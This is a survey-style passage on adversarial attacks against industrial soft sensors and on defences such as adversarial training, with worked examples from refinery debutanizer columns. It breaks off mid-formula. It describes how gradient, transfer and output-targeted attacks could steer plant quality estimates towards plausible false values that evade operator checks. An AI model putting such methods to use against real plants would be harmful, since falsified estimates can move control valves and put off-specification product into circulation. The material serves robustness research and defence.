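# Adversarial training, sensitivity limits and input denoising for industrial soft sensors

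## Soft sensors and what it means for one to be robust

A soft sensor is a model that uses readings a plant already has to estimate a quantity the plant cannot measure quickly or cheaply. The readings, called auxiliary variables, are mostly temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. The estimated quantity, called the primary variable, is usually a measure of product quality, such as the share of an impurity in a fuel. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) lists refineries, steel plants, polymer producers and cement works as the main users. Staff there typically take a quality sample once per eight-hour shift or once per day, and the soft sensor estimates the values in between. If those estimates stay accurate for long enough, engineers make the soft sensor the measuring device in a control loop, where a wrong estimate causes valves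 to move.

Small, deliberate changes to the readings can push such an estimate far from the true value. Researchers have proposed preventing this by training the model on altered readings (adversarial training), limiting how steeply its output can respond to its inputs, or cleaning the readings before the model receives them. Papers on each method call the result a "robust" soft sensor, but the word has at least three meanings in this literature, and a model can be robust in one sense without being robust in another.

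### A refinery example

In *Cyber-Physical LPG Debutanizer Distillation Columns*, Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues (2021) built a soft sensor for a Tüpras refinery in Izmit, Turkey. A debutanizer is a distillation column that separates liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) from heavier hydrocarbons, chiefly pentane (C5). The specification allows at most 2% C5 in the gas. A laboratory analysis can take several hours and is not done every day, so off-specification gas may flow for a long time before anyone knows. The soft sensor estimates C5 from one pressure instrument and one temperature instrument near the top of the column.

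Fitting the model required pairing sensor readings with laboratory results. The instruments take readings every five seconds or every minute, while the laboratory had produced 263 results in total for two columns. Plant experts said that the laboratory's timestamps should be four to five hours earlier but could not give the exact shift, so Rožanec and colleagues took sensor values every 15 minutes across a 90-minute window. Only 14 results, all from one column, exceeded the 2% limit. The model therefore has very few points to learn from in the region that matters most to the refinery, and any method for making it robust has to use those same points.

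Engineers usually try a linear model first and turn to something more complex only if it fails, according to Lawrence and colleagues. A common choice is partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that compresses the auxiliary variables into a few combinations that vary together with the primary variable. It still gives accurate models when the inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring temperatures in a column are, and *Nearest Correlation-Based Input Variable Weighting for Soft-Sensor Design* gives this as the reason for its lasting popularity. The fitted model is a weighted sum. In the form used in *Monitoring Chemical Processes Using Judicious Fusion of Multi-Rate Sensor Data*,

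$$\hat y = \mu_y + \sigma_y\,\beta^{\top} x_s ,$$

where $x_s$ holds the readings after subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, $\beta$ holds the fitted coefficients, and $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ turn the result back into physical units.

Neural networks dominate research on data-driven soft sensors, accounting for about 48% of publications between 2015 and 2023 in the survey by Lawrence and colleagues, against 11% for PLS. Only 13 of 534 publications report industrial use. Three of these concern PLS and four concern support vector machines (an older machine-learning method), while none of the 87 publications on deep networks reports industrial use. Companies do not publish everything they run, so these counts are a poor guide to the absolute number of soft sensors in use. They do suggest that plants have been slow to adopt the kind of model that attacks on neural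 networks target.

### How large is a small alteration?

The model $f$ takes the scaled readings $x$ as input. If someone changes these readings by $e$, the model receives $x+e$ instead. A large enough $e$ ruins any estimate, so a test has to state a limit on its size, called the perturbation budget. The budget consists of a number $\delta$ and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of $e$. Interpreting the budget also requires knowing how the inputs were scaled.

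Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm every reading may move by up to $\delta$, all of them at once. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the total size of the change, taken as the square root of the sum of squares. The $\ell_1$ norm limits the sum of the absolute changes, which lets an attacker spend everything on one reading; some tests get a similar effect by capping the number of readings that may change and letting those move a lot. Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, give formulas for the most damaging change under each norm when the model is linear, or nearly so. For a weighted sum with weights $w_i$, the largest possible shift in the estimate is

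- $\delta \sum_i |w_i|$ under $\ell_\infty$,
- $\delta \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ under $\ell_2$,
- $\delta \max_i |w_i|$ under $\ell_1$.

In a model with 16 inputs, each with a weight of +0.5 or −0.5, a budget of 0.05 lets the estimate shift by up to 0.4 under $\ell_\infty$, 0.1 under $\ell_2$ and 0.025 under $\ell_1$. If a paper reports "a budget of 0.05" without the norm, the maximum shift is uncertain by a factor of 16, even for this small model.

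Scaling matters about as much. Some modellers map each reading's observed range onto 0 to 1, and others divide by the standard deviation. *Soft Sensing of LPG Processes Using Deep Learning* (Sifakis, Sarantinoudis and colleagues, 2023) reports the ranges and standard deviations of readings taken every minute for two years on a two-column LPG unit, which are enough to work out what 0.05 amounts to in physical units.

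| Reading | Observed range | 0.05 of the range | 0.05 of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydrator temperature | 67.1–73.2 °C | 0.31 K | 0.045 K |
| De-ethanizer temperature | 48.6–76.7 °C | 1.4 K | 0.19 K |
| Debutanizer pressure | 10.71–10.86 bar | 0.0075 bar | 0.0014 bar |
| Desulfurizer pressure | 14.37–16.68 bar | 0.12 bar | 0.017 bar |

For comparison, the international standard for industrial platinum thermometers (IEC 60751) allows a class B element an error of about 0.65 K at 70 °C, and a pressure transmitter accurate to 0.1% of a 20 bar span can be wrong by 0.02 bar. All four alterations are smaller than these tolerances with standard-deviation scaling, but with range scaling the de-ethanizer temperature moves by about twice the tolerance and the desulfurizer pressure by about six times. A change within tolerance may still be harmful, because much of an instrument's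 error is a steady offset. A thermometer that has read 0.4 K high for two years does no damage because the model was fitted to those readings, so ordinary operation never tests the model against a new shift of 0.4 K.

Bad data can also distort range scaling. In the Tüpras records, the temperature for one column runs from 0 to 89.7 °C, although the middle half of the values lies between 66.2 and 69.1 °C; the zeros are presumably dead signals. If a modeller scaled those readings to 0–1 without removing the zeros, a budget of 0.05 would allow a change of 4.5 K, more than the width of that middle half. Sometimes a budget cannot be converted to physical units at all. *GRAG-Net* (Alghamdi, 2026) works with a widely used public dataset from an Italian sulfur recovery unit, whose five airflow readings are already scaled to 0–1, so the public file does not show how much air a budget on those inputs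 represents.

### Noise, faults and worst cases

*Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a typical formal definition, in which the output should satisfy $\|f(x+d)-f(x)\|\le\epsilon$ for a disturbance $d$ within some radius. Nearly everyone could accept this definition, but people disagree about which disturbances count and whether the inequality has to hold on average or every time.

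In its least demanding sense, robustness means tolerating random noise. The tester adds independent random errors to the inputs and measures the average loss of accuracy. The errors mostly cancel because they are independent.

Sensor faults are larger and have structure. A signal may stick at one value, drift, or acquire a constant bias. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes how the estimates then move away from the real process, while new sampling, laboratory work and retraining take hours or days. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such faults that disturbs one input channel at a time, in ten ways and at 20 severities. The most severe bias is three standard deviations, which is 60 times a budget of 0.05 standard deviations but affects only one channel.

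Their results also show how much an average can hide. One of their datasets is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant in which 33 variables serve to estimate one concentration. Averaged over all faults, channels and severities, the error of XGBoost (a model made of many small decision trees) rose by only 0.7%. Yet at a quarter of the maximum severity at least one combination of fault and channel had already made it no better than always answering with the training mean. With 33 channels and one disturbed at a time, a single bad channel almost vanishes from the average. (A model that only narrowly beats the mean on clean data would show the same pattern, so the crossing point is not pure evidence of fragility.)

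Worst-case robustness is stricter still, because it depends on the largest error that *any* alteration within the budget can cause, including alterations that no noise source or broken instrument would plausibly produce. Suppose each input of the 16-input model moves up or down by 0.05 at random. The estimate then shifts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and only about one draw in 1,900 shifts it by more than 0.3. If the plant can tolerate a shift of 0.3, the model would probably pass a noise test with a few hundred draws. But an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every reading in the direction that raises the estimate, and so raise it by 0.4 every time. Random moves produce a shift that large, up or down, only about once in 33,000 draws.

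With equal weights, the ratio between the worst case and the typical case is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows as models use more inputs. *Industrial Soft Sensor Optimized by Improved PSO* (Severino, de Lima and de Araújo, 2022) uses a model of a debutanizer, another standard test case, that takes the present and six past values of seven measured variables. This gives 49 inputs and, with equal weights, a ratio of 7.

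Gupta and colleagues measured the same gap on trained neural networks, using random and computed changes of equal $\ell_2$ size. Testing with random noise alone would have revealed almost none of either network's weakness. On a power plant dataset with four inputs, a random change of size 0.1 raised the mean absolute error (MAE) from 0.0064 to 0.0065, while the computed change raised it to 0.0103. On a large industrial dataset of flight arrival times, the MAE was 0.0092 on unaltered data, 0.0096 with random noise and 0.0209 with the computed change.

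Robustness to small input changes also does not guarantee robustness to sensor faults. A model that withstands every change of 0.05 may still fail badly when a sensor sticks three standard deviations from its usual value, because that fault is far outside the perturbation budget.

### How an attack finds the worst case

The worst alteration for a linear model follows directly from its weights, but for a neural network it requires a search. The search usually follows the gradient, which is the derivative of the model's loss or output with respect to each input and which training software already computes. An adversarial example is an input altered within the budget to mislead the model, and a gradient attack uses the gradient to search for one.

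The one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, moves every reading by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss $L$:

$$x' = x + \delta\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L\right).$$

On a linear model this single step already gives the exact worst case under $\ell_\infty$, provided the estimate starts on the side of the true value towards which the step pushes it. Linear models therefore have no immunity. Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, applied the method to an ordinary linear regression that predicts signal loss in a simulated 5G network, and its mean squared error rose from 38.5 to 51.4. (These are wireless data; the arithmetic is the same for a PLS soft sensor.)

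A neural network's gradient changes from place to place, so the direction that looks best at $x$ may not be best at the edge of the budget. Iterative attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and pull the result back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The gain over a single step depends on how curved the model is. Gupta and colleagues started from a one-step solution and found that further gradient steps improved it only marginally, which suggests that their networks were close to linear within the budgets they used. This may not hold for larger models. A gradient attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, because it isn't guaranteed to find the maximum. A weak attack makes a model look safer than it is, and so does gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to the attack while the model stays vulnerable.

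All of this assumes an attacker who knows the model's structure and parameters, which is called the white-box setting. An attacker without that access can instead fit a substitute model to similar data, compute adversarial examples on the substitute and apply them to the real model. This transfer attack works to the extent that the two models have learned similar responses. Legashev and colleagues cite a study of regression on brain signals in which examples computed with full access to one model also misled a model unknown to the attacker. Transfer is one of several black-box methods, meaning methods that don't need the target's parameters. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) changed only one variable, and on Tennessee Eastman data still came close to the success rate of the strongest gradient attack that changes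 all of them. Their target was a fault classifier, where an attack's success is easier to measure than on a soft sensor because the predicted class either changes or doesn't.

### What counts as success

Regression has no such boundary, which, as Gupta and colleagues point out, makes the success of an attack hard to define. They report several measures, including the distance from the altered estimate to the true value and to the model's original estimate. The second isolates the effect of the attack, while the first also includes the clean error, which is the error the model makes on unaltered data. Clean error can be large. For example, the neural network of Sifakis and colleagues estimated C5 with an MAE of 0.061 percentage points, when the standard deviation of C5 was only 0.099. A shift of 0.05 would be hard to notice beside an error of that size, though it would look serious in a more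 accurate model.

The size of an error is also a poor measure of the harm it does. Suppose the LPG contains 2.6% of C5 and the soft sensor reports 1.6%, which is within the limit. The product is off specification and nobody acts. The same one-point error at a true value of 0.2% would not change the decision, since 1.2% is also within the limit. An estimate of 40% would be a much larger error, but any operator would reject it. According to Lawrence and colleagues, engineers recognise a failing soft sensor by values outside the operating range and by estimates that deviate from the laboratory data or correlate poorly with them. A plausible false value passes the range check and can go unnoticed until the next laboratory result, which may be a day away. An attacker may well prefer a moderate error in a chosen direction to the largest error available, and a defence that lowers the average error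 under attack does not necessarily make such a false value harder to produce.

This concern appears in the first work on soft sensors specifically. Kong and Ge (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors*, tested existing attack methods on industrial soft sensors, found them deficient, and designed two algorithms that, in the words of the subtitle, "directly attack output". They say these are better concealed and more likely to lead technicians into wrong operations. The choice of target matters because the gradient of a squared error is $2(f(x)-y)\nabla f(x)$, so an attack on the loss pushes the estimate further in whichever direction it was already wrong. To steer the estimate towards a chosen false value, an attacker needs the derivative of the output itself. Chen, Zhu and He (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Neural Network-Based Industrial Soft Sensors*, added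 two more methods, the mirror output attack and the translation mirror output attack. Work on defences grew out of these papers, and the most direct response was to put adversarial examples into the training data.

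## Adversarial training as a worst-case fitting problem

Ordinary fitting chooses a model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss on the training samples as small as possible. Adversarial training still minimises an average, but it replaces each sample's loss with the largest loss that any change to the readings within the perturbation budget can cause. With squared error and $n$ samples, each pairing readings $x_i$ with a laboratory value $y_i$, the objective is

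$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|e_i\|\le\delta} \bigl(y_i - f_\theta(x_i+e_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

*Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) gives this form for regression. The objective in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), an influential early paper on image classifiers, has the same form. The maximisation inside the sum is the inner problem, and the minimisation over $\theta$ is the outer problem. The two are coupled because the most harmful alteration may change whenever $\theta$ does. The laboratory value $y_i$ stays fixed, which is reasonable if someone has falsified the readings but less so if the process itself has changed.

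### The training loop

For a neural network, training alternates between the two problems.

1. With $\theta$ fixed, search for the most harmful change to each sample in the current batch. The usual search is an iterative gradient attack, $x \leftarrow \Pi\bigl(x + a\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\bigr)$, with step size $a$ and $\Pi$ for the return to the permitted region.
2. Evaluate the loss at the altered readings and move $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers it.
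3. Discard the altered readings and search again for the next batch, since the old ones were harmful to parameters that no longer apply.

Step 2 treats the alterations as constants, although they depend on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this, and Sabelli (2026) uses it for the same purpose in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*. If the inner problem has a single maximiser, the derivative of the maximum with respect to the parameters equals the derivative of the ordinary loss at that maximiser. The theorem applies only to the true maximiser, so if the search stopped somewhere else, the parameter update follows the slope of a different function.

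The search also accounts for all the extra computation, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out. Ten search steps need ten additional gradients before each parameter update, so each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Soft sensors usually have small networks and few laboratory results, so the extra computation matters less for them than for image models.

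Many implementations fit altered and unaltered samples together to limit the loss of accuracy on unaltered data. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, discuss a related objective, TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered sample to the largest gap between the estimates at altered and unaltered readings, with the gap divided by a constant $t$ that the modeller chooses. A small $t$ favours stability over fit. They prove that, for squared error and $t=1$, this objective minus the variance of the measurement noise stays within a constant factor of the worst-case squared error against the true value.

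### The exact worst case for a linear model

A linear soft sensor needs no search. Let $r = y - \beta^\top x$ be its error on an unaltered sample. After an alteration $e$ the error is $r - \beta^\top e$, so the alteration matters only through the single number $\beta^\top e$. The largest value this number can reach defines the dual norm of the coefficients, written $\|\beta\|_*$:

$$\max_{\|e\|\le\delta} \beta^\top e = \delta\,\|\beta\|_* .$$

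If the budget allows $e$ it also allows $-e$, so $\beta^\top e$ can take any value from $-\delta\|\beta\|_*$ to $+\delta\|\beta\|_*$. The worst choice is the end of that range that pushes $r$ further from zero, and therefore

$$\max_{\|e\|\le\delta} \bigl(y-\beta^\top(x+e)\bigr)^2 = \bigl(|r| + \delta\,\|\beta\|_*\bigr)^2 .$$

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove this with Hölder's inequality and construct the alteration that attains the maximum for each norm. The earlier formulas for the largest shift multiply $\delta$ by $\|\beta\|_*$, which under $\ell_\infty$, for example, is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

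If a linear model has coefficients of 0.8 and −0.5, an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.05 can raise the estimate by $0.05\times(0.8+0.5)=0.065$ by increasing the first reading and decreasing the second. If the estimate was already 0.10 too high, the squared loss rises from 0.0100 to $0.165^2 = 0.0272$. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05, the largest possible shift would be 0.047.

Multiplying out the square shows what adversarial training adds to ordinary least squares:

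$$r^2 + 2\delta\|\beta\|_*\,|r| + \delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

The last term is a penalty on large coefficients, of a kind statisticians have used for decades. The middle term is less familiar. It grows with the size of the errors, so the same coefficients add a larger penalty when the model fits poorly. Ribeiro and Schön show that this term at most doubles the total, so the worst-case mean squared error always lies between one and two times the sum of the clean mean squared error and $\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. In the linear case, giving unaltered samples half the weight leaves the $r^2$ term unchanged and halves both added terms.

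The whole objective is convex in $\beta$, so a solver can find its global minimum. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) do this in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* by repeated ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, each pass gives sample $i$ the weight $1+\delta\|\beta\|_2/|r_i|$ and refits the model. Samples that the model already fits closely therefore get the most weight.

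### Two thermocouples

Suppose two thermocouples measure the same tray temperature and an accurate estimate needs a combined coefficient of 0.8 on that temperature. Any pair of coefficients that adds up to 0.8 will fit the plant data about equally well. With a budget of 0.05, the largest shift in the estimate depends on both the coefficients and which thermocouple readings the attacker can alter.

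| Coefficients | One reading altered | Both altered, $\ell_2$ budget | Both altered by the full amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| 1.8 and −1.0 | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.140 |

Splitting the weight equally between the two instruments halves the damage if the attacker can alter only one reading. If the attacker can alter both by the full amount, the split makes no difference, because the attacker can move them together and the coefficients still sum to 0.8. Training against the $\ell_\infty$ budget therefore does not favour using both instruments, though averaging their noise may, and redundancy does not protect the estimate from this attack.

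Ordinary least squares can easily produce a pair of coefficients like 1.8 and −1.0 when two inputs are almost identical, because other pairs fit the data almost equally well. Adversarial training penalises this pair heavily at every budget in the table. Removing such coefficients is probably the most useful thing it does for a linear soft sensor, although partial least squares and ridge regression already did this.

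Ribeiro and Schön extend the split to many inputs. In their example, each of $m$ readings contains a weak signal from the primary variable plus independent noise, and the best model gives them all the same coefficient. Its clean mean squared error falls as $1/m$, but its worst-case error under $\ell_\infty$ grows without limit. This growth depends on their scaling, which keeps the overall length of the input vector constant, so each reading shrinks as more are added while the budget stays fixed. In standard-deviation units, which are more usual for soft sensors, the coefficients in this example sum to 1.41 however many readings there are, so a budget of 0.05 always allows a shift of 0.07. The typical clean error is 0.10 with a hundred readings and 0.03 with a thousand. Adding instruments therefore reduces the clean error but not the shift caused by the attack, which is the larger of the two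 beyond about 200 readings.

### When the result is ridge regression or the lasso

The lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. From the dual norms, we would expect $\ell_\infty$ training to resemble the lasso and $\ell_2$ training to resemble ridge regression. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, work out when the resemblance is exact. They assume that every output $y_i$ is positive, that each input has zero mean over the training samples, and that the fitted coefficients satisfy $\|\beta\|_* \le y_i/\|x_i\|$ for every sample.

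Under these assumptions $\beta^\top x_i$ can never exceed $y_i$, so all the errors have the same sign. Their average size is then simply the average output $\bar y$, whatever the coefficients, and the objective becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 + \bigl(\delta\|\beta\|_* + \bar y\bigr)^2 ,$$

up to a constant. This is mean squared error plus a penalty that depends only on $\|\beta\|_*$. The solution coincides with a lasso solution under $\ell_\infty$ and a ridge solution under $\ell_2$, for some penalty strength, although no closed formula converts one setting into the other.

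No one would install a soft sensor that meets these conditions, because it would underestimate every training sample. The usual linear form first subtracts the mean of the primary variable, which makes about half the outputs negative. Even with positive outputs, a single laboratory result near zero would force the coefficients to be tiny. Outside these conditions, Ribeiro and colleagues have an approximate version for inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, which is closer to practice. In their comparison on medical records of 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables, the coefficients from $\ell_\infty$ training and from the lasso followed almost the same paths as the budget or penalty varied. On the same data, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, noticed that ridge coefficients decay gradually towards zero, while those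 from $\ell_2$ training all collapse to zero at a budget of about 0.3.

For Gaussian data the link to ridge regression is tighter. Sabelli proves that if stochastic gradient descent on the $\ell_2$ objective converges, it ends at the solution of a ridge problem whose penalty depends on the training itself. In the limit of small training steps the penalty follows from setting the derivative of the objective to zero. The mean absolute error of a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ is $0.80s$, which gives

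$$\lambda = \frac{\delta^2 + 0.80\,\delta s/\|\beta\|_2}{1 + 0.80\,\delta\|\beta\|_2/s} .$$

With the coefficients 0.8 and −0.5, a residual standard deviation of 0.3 and a budget of 0.05, all in standard-deviation units, $\lambda$ is 0.0135, which is a light penalty. For two thermocouples with a correlation of 0.99, it reduces the model's response to their common temperature by less than 1% and its response to the difference between them by 57%. So at the budgets typical of this literature, adversarial training leaves a well-determined linear model almost unchanged and acts mainly on directions in which the readings vary little.

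Peng and Yang also cite a result showing that, for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and an $\ell_2$ attack, a ridge estimator whose penalty depends on the size of the attack achieves the best possible rate of convergence. A plant with a linear soft sensor and an $\ell_2$ threat therefore has little to gain from adversarial training over a ridge penalty chosen with the attack in mind.

### More inputs than samples

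Adversarial training stops resembling ridge regression when a model has more inputs than training samples. Many sets of coefficients then fit every sample exactly, and the minimum-norm interpolating fit is the one with the smallest $\|\beta\|_*$. Ridge regression approaches such a fit only as its penalty goes to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training returns the minimum-norm fit for every budget up to a positive threshold and for no budget above that threshold. The proof assumes that no sample's readings are a linear combination of the other samples' readings. The threshold is $\bar\delta = 1/(n\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty)$, where $\hat\alpha$ maximises $\alpha^\top y$ subject to $\|X^\top\alpha\|\le 1$ and $X$ holds one sample per row.

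A single sample shows why the change is abrupt. Suppose its input has length 1 and its output is 1, and let $b$ be the coefficient along the input. Adversarial training minimises the square of $|1-b| + \delta|b|$. If $\delta$ is below 1, raising $b$ towards 1 always removes more error than it adds penalty, so the minimum is at exactly $b=1$. If $\delta$ is above 1, the minimum is at $b=0$. Ridge regression would give $b=1/(1+\lambda)$, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as $\lambda$ grows. In simulations with 60 samples and 200 inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop suddenly to zero at the computed threshold.

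Below the threshold, adversarial training only selects the minimum-norm fit, and changing the budget within this range does not change the coefficients. This does not apply to a linear soft sensor with a few dozen inputs and a few hundred laboratory results, but it may well apply to one fitted to hundreds of spectral channels. The developer of such a sensor could report a model "trained at a budget of 0.01" that is identical to one trained without adversarial training.

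At the other extreme, the best coefficients are all zero once the budget reaches $\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$. For standardised, roughly Gaussian data and an $\ell_\infty$ budget, that is about 1.25 times the largest correlation between any single input and the output. The model then predicts the training mean regardless of the instrument readings, so input perturbations cannot affect it, but it is useless as a soft sensor.

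*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) places these results in a larger family, in which each sample has its own budget and only the combined size of the budgets is limited. If every sample gets the same $\delta$, the method is adversarial training. If the limit is on the sum of the squared budgets, the attacker can concentrate the changes on the samples where they do most harm, and the objective becomes $(\mathrm{RMSE} + \delta\|\beta\|_*)^2$, where RMSE is the root mean squared error. For $\ell_\infty$ changes this gives the square-root lasso. Both extremes, exact interpolation and all-zero coefficients, occur throughout the family.

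### Kernel models

Kernel models, which include support vector regression, compute the estimate as a weighted sum of similarities between the new readings and the training samples. Such a model is linear in transformed features $\phi(x)$ rather than in the readings, so the closed formula for linear models doesn't apply to changes in the readings themselves. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by letting the adversary alter $\phi(x)$ directly. The worst squared loss is then $(|r|+\delta\|f\|_{\mathcal H})^2$, where $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ measures how rough the fitted function is. This is an upper bound on the loss from a corresponding set of changes to the readings, since not every altered feature vector comes from a possible reading.

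They tested the method on Abalone, a standard regression dataset of shellfish measurements, and scored it with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | −0.16 |
| Adversarial training on the inputs ($\ell_\infty$) | 0.57 | −0.11 |
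| Adversarial training on the features, budget 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial training on the features, budget 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Training directly against altered inputs, the standard method, minimises an approximate worst case. It gained almost nothing over ordinary kernel ridge regression under the type of attack it was meant for. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimise. The training budget may also explain the result, because the paper gives it for the input version as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another, and the smaller figure would be half the size of the attack.

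*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) has limited relevance to soft sensors. All its experiments are on classifiers, mostly of images, where kernel models lost accuracy more slowly under attack than normally trained networks. Its convex training method requires a loss with a bounded slope. The slope of squared error is unbounded, so the method does not carry over to a soft sensor fitted by least squares.

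### Does the budget describe a real attacker?

A norm and a number $\delta$ are convenient for the mathematics, but an intruder in a plant network controls particular instruments and has particular alarms to avoid. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) models these constraints more directly. The attacker can alter at most $B$ sensors, with a separate limit for each sensor. A detector predicts every sensor's reading from the others, and the attacker has to keep each reading close enough to its prediction to avoid an alarm.

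For a linear soft sensor, the first two restrictions are easy to include because the largest shift is the sum of the $B$ largest products of a sensor's limit and its absolute coefficient. The detector has a larger effect. For the thermocouples with coefficients 1.8 and −1.0, the worst $\ell_\infty$ attack moves the readings in opposite directions and shifts the estimate by 0.14. If an alarm sounds whenever the two readings disagree by more than 0.03, the largest undetected shift is 0.07. Training against the full $\ell_\infty$ budget would be partly redundant, because comparing the two readings already catches the worst attack. It would also not cover an attacker who fully controls one transmitter and can move its reading by far more than 0.05.

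The attacker may also aim for a specific false prediction rather than the largest error, as *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) assumes. This is a minor problem for linear models, because the possible shifts in the prediction are symmetric and shrinking $\|\beta\|_*$ limits them in both directions. A neural network's prediction, however, can be hard to shift in the direction tested during training but still easy to shift in the opposite direction.

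Stefansson and colleagues show that a training budget proportional to $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, for $d$ inputs and $n$ laboratory results, gives good accuracy on *unaltered* data without any knowledge of the noise level. This budget shrinks as laboratory results accumulate, but the size of the changes an intruder can make does not. In the 2023 experiments on linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues found that matching the training budget to the attack's budget did not always give the lowest error under attack.

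### Does the search find the worst alteration?

For a linear model, the inner problem can be solved exactly, because the loss depends on the alteration only through $\beta^\top e$ and the maximum has to be at one end of a known interval. A network's output is a curved function of the readings, so the inner problem can have many local maxima. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes how a gradient search can also stop at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but higher loss lies nearby. Ghafouri and colleagues prove that their attacker's problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They solve it exactly for linear detectors, as a mixed-integer program, but find only a local optimum for neural networks.

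Gradient search can fail even on a simple network. The rectified linear unit, the most common building block, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. At an input of −0.01 its slope is zero, so a search that starts there does not move, even though a budget of 0.05 would allow it to reach 0.04 and raise the output from 0 to 0.04. In regression, the search can also fail because the gradient of squared error contains the factor $f(x)-y$. This factor is zero on a sample that the network fits exactly, so the gradient vanishes however steep the network is around that sample. Starting the search from a random point within the budget helps with both problems but does not guarantee that it will find the worst case.

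Such misses matter more during training than in a one-off test, because the outer problem minimizes the loss at whatever perturbation the search finds. It can lower that loss by making the model less sensitive or by making the search fail (gradient masking). Both look the same in the training record, so a low adversarial training loss is evidence of a low worst-case error only if a stronger search confirms it.

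### Does the true value stay the same?

The objective compares the model's estimate from altered readings with the laboratory value for the original readings. This is correct for a falsified signal, because adding 0.3 K to a temperature reading in the control network does not change the composition in the column. But if the column actually warms by 0.3 K, the composition changes, and a model trained this way responds too little.

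Imaizumi proves that ordinary adversarial training with a fixed budget is inconsistent in regression, meaning that the fitted function does not converge to the true one even with unlimited data, because the recorded output does not change when the input is altered. For example, suppose there is one Gaussian input in standard-deviation units, the true slope is 0.8, the noise standard deviation is 0.3 and the budget is 0.05. The fitted slope then converges to about 0.787 as the plant collects more samples. That bias is small, but it grows with the budget and with the noise in the laboratory analysis.

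Imaizumi's remedy is to first fit a smooth estimate of the output, for example with a nearest-neighbour method, and use its value at the altered reading as the target. The network then converges to the true function at the best possible rate, measured by its largest error anywhere. This remedy suits genuine changes in the process, but if the signal is falsified, it trains the model to follow the false reading. The soft sensor receives the same numbers in both situations, so no choice of target can be right for both. Distinguishing the two requires further information, such as readings from a second instrument that the attacker hasn't reached.

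## Adversarial training methods built for soft sensors

One source of such further information is a mechanistic model, which calculates the primary variable from physical laws instead of fitting it to plant data. A group at Xi'an University of Technology in China first used mechanistic models to design an attack on soft sensors, then used them to develop training methods that should make soft sensors resistant to it without reducing their accuracy on unaltered readings.

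### An attacker with no laboratory values

A gradient attack on the loss needs the true value $y$. An intruder in the plant network can read the temperatures and pressures but may not have $y$, because the laboratory may not have analysed the product yet. *When Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors Encounter Reliability Challenges* (Guo, Liu and Liu, 2024) introduces the knowledge-guided adversarial attack (KGAA), which replaces the missing value with the output of a mechanistic model.

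KGAA is a transfer attack, so the search runs on a substitute network $f$ that the attacker has trained. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, give an objective of this form:

$$\max_{\|e\|_\infty\le\delta}\; -\bigl(f(x+e)-y_m\bigr)^2 \;-\; \frac{r}{|f(x+e)-y_m|} ,$$

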